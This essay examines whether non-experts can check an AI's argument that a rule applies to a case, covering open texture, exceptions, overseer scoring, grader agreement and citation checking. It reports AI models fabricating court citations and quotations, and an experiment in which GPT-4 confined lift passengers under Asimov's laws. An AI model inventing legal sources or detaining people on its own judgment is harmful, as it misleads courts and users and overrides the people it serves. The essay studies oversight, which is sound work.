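# Can a Non-Expert Check an AI's Argument That a Rule Applies to a Case?

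## What connects a rule to a case

People ask AI systems whether a rule covers their situation, such as whether the law lets them leave a lease early or whether a post breaks a platform's policy. The system gives an answer and usually a chain of reasons for it. An *argued connection* is a chain of reasons for thinking that a rule does or does not apply to a case. The *overseer* is the person who has to accept or reject it. Often the overseer is also a *non-expert*, meaning someone without training in the body of rules at issue. A surgeon reading an argument about tenancy law is a non-expert, and so is a tenancy lawyer reading one about aircraft certification.

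The need is easiest to measure among people who go to court without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that US state courts receive about twenty million cases a year and that roughly three quarters involve at least one person without a lawyer. In 2013, 98% of tenants in New York eviction proceedings had no lawyer.

Some of these people now bring an AI's argument with them. *Man Used AI to Appeal Eviction, but It Invented Court Quotations* (InternetUA, 2026, in Ukrainian) describes the appeal of Samuel Robinson, a tenant in Tennessee, whose brief cited real cases but gave them wrong dates and invented quotations. He also misquoted the state law on a landlord's duty to maintain a home. The court remarked that the quotation would have helped him a great deal if it had been accurate, but he lost. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins,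 2026) describes a London tenant named David, who looked up the rents of similar flats and had an AI model draft his challenge to a rise of £17.92 a month. He won a rent cut of about $279 a month. Neither outcome shows much about how well the two men could judge an argument. Robinson had a weak case anyway, since a legal aid lawyer said he had no defence once he fell behind on the rent. David won, but he might have filed the draft just as readily if it had been bad.

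People inside companies face the same task. A moderator may have to agree or disagree with a model's recommendation to remove a post, based on the reasons it gives under the platform's policy. AI developers face the task when models grade other models' outputs against written principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises a reply using a principle drawn at random from a list, and later a model picks which of two replies better follows such a principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method has no explicit check on whether the principle applies to the situation. A person who audits those grades has to check this themselves.

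### A lease and a broken boiler

Consider an invented rule, which belongs to no real legal system. A tenant may end a lease without penalty if

- (a) the home is uninhabitable,
- (b) the tenant has given written notice, and
- (c) 14 days have passed without repair,

unless the tenant caused the damage.

The facts are invented too. The boiler failed in winter. The tenant texted the landlord about it, and 16 days passed without a repair. Before the failure, the tenant had refused access for servicing.

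The tenant asks an AI system whether the rule applies, and it argues as follows:

1. A tenant may end a lease without penalty when (a), (b) and (c) hold, unless the tenant caused the damage.
2. The boiler failed in winter. A home without heating in winter is uninhabitable, so (a) holds.
3. The tenant told the landlord by text message. A text message is writing, so (b) holds.
4. Sixteen days passed without a repair, which is more than 14, so (c) holds.
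5. The tenant refused access for servicing, but missing a service does not break a boiler. The tenant did not cause the damage, and the exception does not apply.
6. The tenant may therefore end the lease without penalty.

It reads well. Whether it is right is another matter, and experts might disagree about it.

An argument that a rule applies to a case has six parts: the rule's text, its elements, the facts, the classification of the facts under each element, the exceptions, and the conclusion. An *element* is a condition that must hold for the rule to apply. The elements here are (a), (b) and (c). An *exception* is a condition that stops the rule from applying even when all its elements hold.

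Any of these parts can contain a mistake. One of Robinson's mistakes was in the text itself. Even an accurate text can have two readings. *Law and Logic* (Prakken and Sartor, 2015), a review of how logicians model legal argument, gives the example of a notice inviting applications from persons with "a degree in economics and in law". The notice could mean that applicants need both degrees or that either will do.

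The elements only work jointly. Sartor, in a chapter called *Defeasible Reasoning as Argumentation*, illustrates this with a €100 fine for driving through the city centre at more than 50 km per hour. Being in the centre is no reason for the fine, and neither, under that rule, is the speed alone. So an argument that is excellent on (a) and (c) and wrong on (b) fails completely, whatever impression the excellent parts leave. Someone arguing that the rule does *not* apply needs only one missing element. (Even then the tenant may have some other way out of the lease. The rule gives one sufficient route, and there may be others.)

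Facts are easy to confuse with classifications. Step 2 moves from the fact that the boiler failed to the classification of the home as uninhabitable, and it relies on the unstated premise that the home had no other heating. Sartor notes that arguments in ordinary language usually leave out some of the premises they need. Classifying facts also takes a different kind of reasoning from establishing them, which Prakken and Sartor describe as often probabilistic, whereas classification relies on analogy, precedent and the weighing of interests. The reasoning is mostly deductive only at the end, when someone draws the legal consequence from facts already classified.

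The argument also has to include the relevant facts. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers used a mock online court portal to draft claims from the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting the legally relevant details. Lou and Shin also cite a 2025 test in which language models given prompts with missing information answered by silently assuming values for the missing facts 41.1% of the time. A tenant who doesn't know that the refused service visit matters may never mention it, in which case the argument loses step 5 and looks shorter and cleaner.

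### Open texture

Steps 2, 3 and 5 each test whether a fact fits a general word: *uninhabitable*, *written*, *caused*. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why this can be hard. In 1958 he used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, which he developed in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates have some features of the plain cases but lack others, and the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether the rule covers them. Hart used the term *open texture* to mean that general words clearly apply to some cases, but at some point it becomes indeterminate whether they apply.

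Better drafting reduces the problem but does not remove it. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans cars for the sake of peace and quiet has not yet decided whether to ban a child's electric toy car, and has to decide when one appears. Rules of interpretation cannot remove the problem either, because they too consist of general words. Someone still has to judge whether the new case resembles the plain case closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart thought this judgment was in effect a choice, though one that people can defend with reasons.

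In the lease case, a posted letter is the plain case of written notice. A text message is similar because it also consists of words the landlord can keep, but it is less formal, and the landlord may miss it or take it for a casual complaint. Step 3 mentions the similarity but not these differences. Courts may also have already decided whether a text message counts as written notice. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's theory to specifying AI behaviour, emphasises how past decisions settle what a rule's words leave open. A non-expert who finds step 3 obvious may not know that such decisions exist.

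The problem gets worse as the words get more abstract. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger told the model about a lockdown against a deadly virus. When a couple then asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside. It let them out after being told that time had passed, and its stated reason was that holding them longer risked more harm than good. GPT-4 gave a reason based on harm for both decisions, under the same rule.

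Language models agree with people to some degree about more concrete terms. *Speaking of Language* (2026) discusses research on how models interpret legal wording. It describes some correlation between the models' interpretations and human judgments, but also implausible answers when a model has to say yes or no.

Hart thought that at least the plain cases were beyond dispute. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the example of a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) reads this as an attack on the idea that language alone can fix a core of clear cases. For Fuller, nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. If he is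 right, an argument that only matches words to facts is incomplete, even when the match looks perfect. But Hart's original point still has force. He was answering legal realists, who he thought had studied so many hard appeals that they underestimated how often rules apply without dispute. An overseer will meet plenty of easy cases, but an AI can state a borderline classification as flatly as an easy one. Steps 3 and 4, for example, are written in the same tone.

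### Defeasibility

An argument can classify every fact it mentions correctly and still fail because of something it leaves out. A conclusion is *defeasible* when good reasons support it but a further fact or rule can overturn it, even though the original reasons remain true. Sartor uses the textbook example of Tweety. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, although Tweety is still a bird. In a valid deduction, by contrast, the conclusion still follows whatever premises are added.

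In Sartor's notation the lease rule looks like this, where the double arrow means "then presumably":

a ∧ b ∧ c ⇒ the tenant may end the lease without penalty

Add the fact that the tenant caused the damage, and the conclusion goes while a, b and c stay exactly as they were.

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Sartor gives an example based on simplified versions of three rules in the Italian civil code. John deliberately smashes Tom's car, and people who culpably cause damage are liable. However, John lacked mental capacity at the time, and people without capacity are not liable. But his incapacity came from taking illegal drugs, and the exception does not cover people who brought their incapacity on themselves. Sartor works backwards from the last argument, using the principle that an argument stands if no argument that defeats it stands. Nothing defeats the argument about the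 drugs, so it stands and defeats the incapacity argument. No standing argument then defeats the original one, so John is liable. A reader who stopped before the third rule would have concluded that he was not. Another clause could likewise change the answer in the lease example, for instance by excusing tenants who turn away engineers arriving unannounced at midnight.

The word "unless" also leaves open who has to prove what. Sartor describes an Italian rule that makes a producer liable when its product harms a consumer, unless someone shows that the producer was not at fault, so the consumer does not have to prove fault. If the lease exception works similarly, the landlord has to show that the refused visit led to the breakdown, and without such evidence the tenant hardly needs step 5. If the tenant instead has to prove that the refused visit did not lead to the breakdown, step 5 is weak,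 because it is only a general remark about boilers and gives no evidence about this one.

Machines can lose exceptions too. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), on converting statutes into code, warns that automated parsers often treat exceptions as optional modifiers, so the resulting code can omit them silently. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested leading language models on rules with one "unless" inside another. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 scenarios about an invented spacecraft statute. Ten more attempts at each of the seven failures produced no correct answer, so a user who asked again would have got the same mistake. By April, most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The results call for some caution because Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine that competes with such models, but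 they report the improvement themselves.

Open texture and defeasibility are separate problems, although Hart tied them together. Schauer (2011) argues in *On the Open Texture of Law* that Hart was mistaken to think open texture makes legal rules necessarily defeasible. In the lease rule, "uninhabitable" would be just as vague if there were no exception, and the exception would defeat the conclusion even if every word were precise. Hart also believed that nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule in advance. He observed that a promise to visit a friend gives way when someone else falls dangerously ill, and that there is still a rule about keeping promises. An overseer who has dealt with every written exception may therefore still have missed an unwritten one.

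### Checking an argument and solving a case

Researchers have proposed several protocols for presenting arguments to an overseer. An *advocate*, human or model, argues for one conclusion, and a *judge*, also human or model, reads the arguments and decides. In *consultancy*, there is only one advocate. The tenant reading the AI's six steps is the judge in a consultancy, since nobody argues for the landlord. In *debate*, two advocates argue for opposing answers. In the tenant's case, a second model would argue for the landlord, most likely by attacking step 5.

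Under either protocol, the judge checks arguments rather than solving the case. To solve it, a tenant would have to find the rule, work out which facts matter, classify them, and search for exceptions. To check someone else's argument, the tenant has to decide whether each written step is true and whether the conclusion follows. That can be far less work, though some steps are much easier to check than others. Someone who solves the case alone and then compares answers has not checked the argument, and would accept bad reasoning for a correct conclusion.

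Defeasibility blurs the distinction between checking an argument and solving the case. The overseer can't find a missing exception by checking the six written steps, however carefully. To rule one out, the overseer has to search rules and facts outside the argument, which is much of the work of solving the case.

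## How a checker is scored when the right answer may be disputed

Suppose an overseer reads 100 arguments like the one about the boiler. Eighty reach the right conclusion, and for now we assume nobody disputes which ones. The overseer accepts 72 of the 80 right arguments (90%) and 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%). The overseer correctly rejects the other 8 wrong arguments, so 72 + 8 = 80 of the 100 verdicts are correct.

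Raw accuracy depends heavily on how many of the arguments are right. Suppose 80 of 100 arguments are right, and an overseer correctly judges 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overseer's raw accuracy is 80%, but someone who accepted all 100 without reading them would also score 80%. *Balanced accuracy* removes this dependence by averaging the score on the right arguments and the score on the wrong ones. The overseer's 90% and 40% average to 65%. Accepting everything gets 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

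A *false acceptance* means accepting an argument whose conclusion is wrong, and a *false rejection* means rejecting one whose conclusion is right. Here the rates are 60% and 10%. Both rates are worth keeping because the mistakes have different consequences. A tenant who falsely accepts the argument about the boiler moves out and may owe months of rent, while one who falsely rejects it stays in a cold flat they could have left.

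### Distrust and discrimination

*Discrimination* is the ability to accept sound arguments more often than unsound ones. A simple measure of it is the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is 90 − 60 = 30 points in the example. Now take a more suspicious overseer, who accepts 50% of the right arguments and 20% of the wrong ones. The gap is still 30 points and balanced accuracy is still 65%, but the number of correct verdicts changes a lot with the mix of arguments:

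| | 80 of 100 arguments right | 20 of 100 arguments right |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting overseer (90% and 60%) | 80 correct | 50 correct |
| Suspicious overseer (50% and 20%) | 56 correct | 74 correct |
| Accepts everything | 80 correct | 20 correct |

Either overseer can look much better than the other, even though they are equally able to tell good arguments from bad ones. So a warning that only makes people warier will look like a success in any experiment where most of the arguments are bad.

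*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports similar numbers for real reviewers. Clinicians judged a language model's long answers to medical exam questions, most of which were chosen because the model had answered them incorrectly. On the 222 questions with a reliable answer, a clinician accepted 92% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones. Raw accuracy was 58%, lower than the 72% a reviewer would get by rejecting every answer unread. Balanced accuracy was 68%, so the clinician could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

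Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only about 20% of the set right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. Neither figure changed noticeably for the other clinicians. The questions after the warning were different from those before it, so it is hard to know what caused the improvement.

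*Calibration* concerns stated confidence. An overseer is well calibrated if about 80% of the arguments they call "80% likely to be right" are right, and similarly for other levels. Someone who said "80%" to every argument in the first example would be perfectly calibrated and would have no discrimination at all. (A judge's persuadability, meaning how far the verdict follows the advocate's skill, needs a separate measure again.)

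All of these scores require someone to label each argument right or wrong, and an argument labelled right because of its conclusion may still contain bad reasoning. In the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, programmers found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that gave the correct verdict on a piece of code. An overseer who rejects one of those 323 arguments has made a false rejection by the definition above, but may have noticed a real problem. Asking the overseer to name the flaw helps to distinguish such rejections from mistaken ones, but it makes the test harder.

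### Where a right answer comes from

The easiest way to get a right answer is to invent the rule and fix the answer along with it, as Simpson and colleagues did with their spacecraft statute. This works well for testing whether a reader can combine elements and follow an exception to an exception. It is a poor way to measure the effect of a lack of training, because nobody has practised spacecraft law. Invented rules with fixed answers also tend to leave out open texture. The lease rule is invented too, but it has no fixed answer until someone stipulates whether a text message counts as writing, and that stipulation removes a hard part of the overseer's job.

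Some cases under real rules have settled, easy answers, such as whether a car may enter a park that bans vehicles. These cases are a good test of basic competence, including whether jurors can apply an instruction to plain facts. However, a wrong argument about an easy case usually looks wrong, so a high score is weak evidence that a checker can judge harder arguments. Cases that look open but that a court has already settled are a better test of this, because the checker can only get them right reliably by looking outside the argument.

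Another source is expert agreement. Most data sets of annotated errors rely on it, but few cover rule application. *FindTheFlaws* covers medicine, mathematics, science, code and the constructed language Lojban, and also has a small legal part with 10questions adapted from a bar exam guide. Five are on contract law and five on evidence law, and each question has two arguments for each of its two possible answers. Three attorneys familiar with the field reviewed every sentence of the arguments. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two of them objected, ambiguous if one did, and correct if none did. Of the 522 sentences, 223 were correct, 196 flawed and 103 ambiguous.

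That is close to what an overseer does, though the readers were lawyers. Measured against these labels, a single attorney accepted 96% of the correct sentences and 18% of the flawed ones. The attorney's explanation of what was wrong matched the reference explanation for only 59% of the flawed sentences. The data are limited as evidence about lay readers. They cover only forty arguments, written by GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, which wrote much less persuasively than current models do. Labelling sentence by sentence also leaves no obvious place to mark an exception that the argument never mentions.

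Scoring only the sentences on which experts agree excludes about a fifth of them here. Recchia and colleagues excluded a larger share of the medical questions, setting aside as unreliable the 97 of 319 cases in which neither clinician reached the answer in the key. Even the Lojban questions, which asked whether a sentence obeyed the language's grammar and had answers verified by a parser, were disputed. One of the two expert reviewers thought that neither answer was correct in 18 of the 48.

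Unanimity does seem to be a good filter. In *CompOrca* (2026), a model voted five times on whether each response complied with the user's request. Unanimous votes matched human labels 97% of the time, after reweighting to the full data set. When one or two of the five votes were for non-compliance, the majority matched the human label less than half the time. But a score on the unanimous cases measures how well the overseer does on cases that nobody disputes, and people mostly don't bring those to court.

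### Cases on which judges split

By contrast, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge on the panel dissented. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, with the names changed so that other models would not recognise it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked three leading models of the time which party should win, 20 times per question, with randomness set to its minimum.

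A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, and all three were unstable on only 24 of the 500. These are old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite parties and found none of the analyses unsound, so an overseer shown only one answer from a pair would have had no flaw to find. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One case, for example, depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. The models said it did when they struck the restriction down and said it did not when they upheld it.

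Split decisions are therefore a bad test of whether an overseer accepts right arguments and rejects wrong ones. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme scored the models against the court's majority, the models matched it 54%, 53% and 46% of the time. The other answers are hard to call errors, because one of the three federal judges had reached the same conclusion. Split decisions are better for testing whether an overseer notices that a case is close. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also points out that picking a winner requires weighing every issue in a case, so the outcome can't be used to test a single question, such as whether a text message is writing.

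The three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, far more than any of them agreed with the court, so agreement between models would have been a poor substitute for the court's answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have slanted the questions, or that similar training made the models favor the same side.

### How often graders agree

This matters because AI developers often use models to grade whether outputs comply with a written specification, and nobody has an answer key for those judgments. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, and had them grade 5,000 responses to requests that set two values against each other. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses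 as problematic, o3 flagged 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%. Each pair of models agreed between 68% and 77% of the time.

Raw agreement has the same defect as raw accuracy. Two graders who flagged responses at random, at the rates of Claude 4 Sonnet and o3, would already agree about 51% of the time. The usual correction is *kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

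Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. That pair agreed 67.5% of the time, with 51% expected by chance, so their kappa is about 0.34. For all three graders together, Zhang and colleagues report 0.42. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same label. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, includes a scale on which one label made up 98% of the ratings. Two annotators agreed 95% of the time on that scale, but their kappa was zero.

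Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined were about interpretation. In one, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied a detailed one. The grader o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it, judging that leaving out well-established theories was incompatible with the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. A non-expert could reasonably find either argument convincing.

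Agreement is higher for narrower rules. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether responses violated one of nine specific requirements and agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. Three recent models agreed with them 72% to 82% of the time. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.86 between human and model graders, over 24,000 judgments about rules written for particular scenarios. Some of the disagreement elsewhere comes from graders being inconsistent with themselves. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether a principle applied to a pair of responses and, if so, which response it favoured. Different models agreed 83% of the time on the first question and 72% on the second. A single model asked repeatedly agreed with itself only 87% and 81% of the time.

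Human experts can also disagree about the right answer. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which is about operational planning rather than law, four planners had an agreement kappa of 0.42 and split two against two on 26 of 190 items. When experts disagree this much, no grader can match their answers very well.

### What more detailed rules change

An obvious response is to write better rules. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced one-paragraph definitions of categories such as harassment with long documents full of rulings on edge cases. The one on harassment runs to over 300 lines. With the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 real conversations. With the long ones, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3. (Harmful conversations are rare, so most of the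 1,000 were never in doubt.)

People benefited less from the long documents. On a separate set of deliberately harmful requests, three human annotators were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three models reading the same text. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often reacted to alarming words without working through the rule, or put a conversation in a neighbouring category. This is discouraging for overseers, because a rule precise enough to settle the hard cases may be too long for a person to apply. The models' remaining disagreements mostly came from real ambiguities, with each model citing a different provision of the same document.

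He and colleagues studied the problem more systematically. They turned 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into rules of the form "your response must...". Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On the rule that the response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. That rule gives a grader little basis for judging a response such as a soup recipe.

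They measured disagreement as *entropy*. If a fraction p(y) of the interpreters give verdict y, the entropy for that conversation is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With two possible verdicts, the entropy is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five models gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97. The main score is the average over 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT.

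In one experiment, He et al. kept the rules fixed and told the five grader models how to read them. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose, and gave all five models the same strategy each time. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, entropy (a measure of disagreement) was highest or nearly highest when the models had no strategy. Many strategies improved agreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit. Without a strategy, all five models tended to read rules broadly.

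Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can raise entropy, although He and colleagues also argue that it can't. If ten strategies lead to "complies" and two to "violates", the entropy is 0.65, but permitting only one strategy for each answer raises it to 1. Their experiment avoids this problem because everyone gets a single strategy.

The other experiment changed the rules. One model, prompted with each of the 12 strategies in turn, played 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed rewordings, and the procedure favoured those that reduced the interpreters' disagreement. In one version it simply kept the best candidate in each round. In another, reinforcement learning trained the smaller model, with a penalty for straying far from the original text. This experiment used five other rules, and the best rewordings had a large effect on the 5,000 conversations:

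| What the rule concerns | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and reputation | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Much of the new agreement probably comes from responses that have nothing to do with the rule, because the revised wording clearly lets them pass. The original rule on torture requires a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revised one requires only that a response not "promote or condone" it. A literal reader could fail a soup recipe under the original because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe plainly passes under the revision. The rules on privacy and freedom of thought changed in the same way, from a duty to respect something to a duty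 not to violate it.

Most of the seven people who checked the rewordings that He and colleagues selected saw no substantial shift in meaning. Still, a duty to oppose torture differs from a duty not to promote it. He and colleagues accept that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that a rule means what its author intended. For example, a rule that every response passes would have an entropy of zero.

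Graders can also agree on a verdict that looks wrong. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec about preventing imminent harm, which tells the assistant to give a disclaimer and generic advice. Model graders failed several responses for explaining how to perform CPR, even though that explanation would have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues think the graders followed the letter of the rule and missed its spirit, as Fuller might have said. Someone who reads rules by their wording could answer that the graders were right and the rule was bad, and more agreement among graders would not settle that dispute.

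### When both answers are defensible

Most tests make the overseer choose between "applies" and "does not apply". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this *forced choice* with asking for a *response set*, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose 30% of readers think only "applies" is reasonable for the lease case, 20% think only "does not apply" is, and 50% think both are. If those who accept both answers pick "applies" 80% of the time when forced to choose, "applies" gets 30 + 40 = 70% of the answers. If they pick it 20% of the time, it gets 30 + 10 = 40%. The readers' opinions are the same in both cases, but nobody can recover them from the forced answers without knowing how people break ties.

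How disputed answers are handled affects which grader looks best. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate comments for toxicity. The usual forced-choice validation selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. The method of combining labels also affects results. In *TenetBench*, one rate based on human labels was 13.6% when an adjudicator decided and 18.9% when the majority of three annotators did.

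An overseer should be able to report that both answers are defensible. But someone who has not understood the argument can also say "both" to avoid being wrong, and an overseer who says it every time is useless. One remedy is to mix invented rules that have a fixed answer with appeals that split the judges. On the invented rules, "both" should count as a failure to tell the right answer from the wrong one. On the split appeals, it should count as correct, and a confident choice of one side should count against the overseer. A percentage alone isn't enough, because "50%" may mean that the law is unsettled or that the overseer did not understand the argument.

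Asking the checker which step the answer depends on helps more. For the boiler, a good checker might report that the rule applies if a text message counts as written notice and the refused service visit did not cause the failure. A checker who has simply lost track of the argument will struggle to write that. Such a report is also more useful to the tenant, who has to decide whether to move out whatever the experts think, and who could remove the doubt about notice by posting a letter and waiting another 14 days.

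## Which steps of the argument a non-expert can check

The tenant can check step 4 of the boiler argument with a calendar. Sixteen days is more than 14, and legal training would not help anyone see that. Step 2 is much harder to check, because whether a flat without heating is "uninhabitable" depends on how courts have used the word, which the tenant can't learn by looking at the flat. Roughly speaking, the more a step depends on material outside the argument, the more work it takes to check and the harder it is to spot a mistake.

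### Existence and wording

Suppose the AI supports step 3 with a court decision that accepted a text message as written notice. The tenant's cheapest check is to look the decision up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, which opens the case that a citation points to. Using it takes no training, and a fabricated case is easy to recognise, since the search finds nothing or opens a case with a different name. (A blank result is not quite proof. A ruling from a small local court may be real and still missing from the database.)

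Many people skip this check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (material that a model made up), 1,264 of them from 2026. Most such cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

Newer models do not always make up fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and looked up the roughly 8,000 citations it produced. They counted a citation as fabricated only if the case did not exist or had a different name. The fabricated share was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, but the rise after 2024 is a reason not to assume that each release will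 fabricate fewer citations.

An AI's citations of statutes seem more reliable than its citations of precedents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator flagged 66.9% of the models' mentions of precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their mentions of statutes. Statutes are also easier to find, so the tenant could start by reading the rule.

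Quotations are nearly as easy to check as citations. The tenant opens the source and searches for the quoted words, and if they aren't there, the quotation is wrong. This check would have caught Samuel Robinson's invented quotations before the court did. The comparison has to be exact, because a false quotation rarely looks odd. To make test material, Liu and colleagues changed "falls within those carve-outs" in a real brief to "resides within those exclusions", and nothing in the new wording shows that it was altered. An exact quotation can also mislead, most simply by leaving out an exception that comes right after it, such as a clause beginning with "unless".

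A word search also can check only quoted text. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and did not verify the citations. When the other side complained of invented quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Anyone could have found the invented quotations in a minute or two, but finding the errors in the corrected version meant reading the cases.

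### What the source supports

Lawyers find that specialised legal tools, like general chatbots, can cite a real case for a claim it does not support. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience of US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. One interviewee gave the example of asking the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases, whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split but that one court accepts the defence under certain conditions, and cite a real case that turns out not to say so when the lawyer reads it. Interviewees found mistakes like this harder to detect than obvious citation errors. They were describing their own experience, so the interviews do not measure how often such mistakes occur.

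To check whether a decision supports step 3, the tenant has to read the relevant part of it. Sometimes that is enough to spot a mistake, for example if the decision is about a car accident and never mentions notice. But judges often set out an argument at length before rejecting it, and a lay reader may find the sentence the AI relied on without realising that the judge was describing the losing side's position. A lay reader may also mistake a dissenting opinion for the court's decision.

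The tenant could try giving this job to another model. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on 1,300 short legal texts, most of them excerpts from real appeal briefs, after altering half of the texts to contain errors. GPT-5 with search tools caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Page references matter because they save a reader from going through the whole judgment. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

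The larger difficulty is false alarms. Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its *recall*), and its F1 score was 55.0%. F1 combines recall, R, with *precision*, P, the share of flagged citations that really are wrong:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives about 41%, so more than half of the flags were counted as false alarms. A few of those may have been real mistakes, because the checker also found errors that were already in the original briefs. Still, a tenant using this tool would have to read the flagged cases to find out which warnings to believe, which is the task the tool was supposed to remove.

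A decision can exist and support the claim but no longer be the law because a later court has overturned it. The text of the old decision won't show this, so lawyers check a *citator*, a service that tracks what later courts have done with each case. Hicks notes that commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions, and that the Free Law Project is still building a free one. The price is a barrier for some lawyers too, including a defender interviewed by Cheong and colleagues who could not afford Westlaw.

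### Elements and facts

The tenant can check whether the argument covers every element by comparing its steps with the conditions in the text of the rule. Here, conditions (a), (b) and (c) each have a step. If the AI had skipped (b), a careful reader could notice the omission without knowing any law. This check works as long as the whole rule is in one place. Courts sometimes read a further condition into a rule, and a tenant who checks every condition in the text can still miss that one.

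Models make this kind of mistake even when given the relevant law. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave models 175 multiple-choice problems on US civil procedure, along with the rules and exceptions needed to solve them, and sorted the flaws in the models' reasoning into types. One broad type, which they call misinterpretation, includes applying a rule incompletely and leaving out part of the material supplied. Some chains of reasoning reached the right answer from false or incomplete premises. The models were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones, so the error types are more useful now than the error rates.

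The tenant can check the facts better than any lawyer can. The tenant knows when the boiler failed, what the text message said and whether anyone came to repair it. If the AI wrote that the tenant had sent two messages when there was only one, the tenant would notice the mistake at once.

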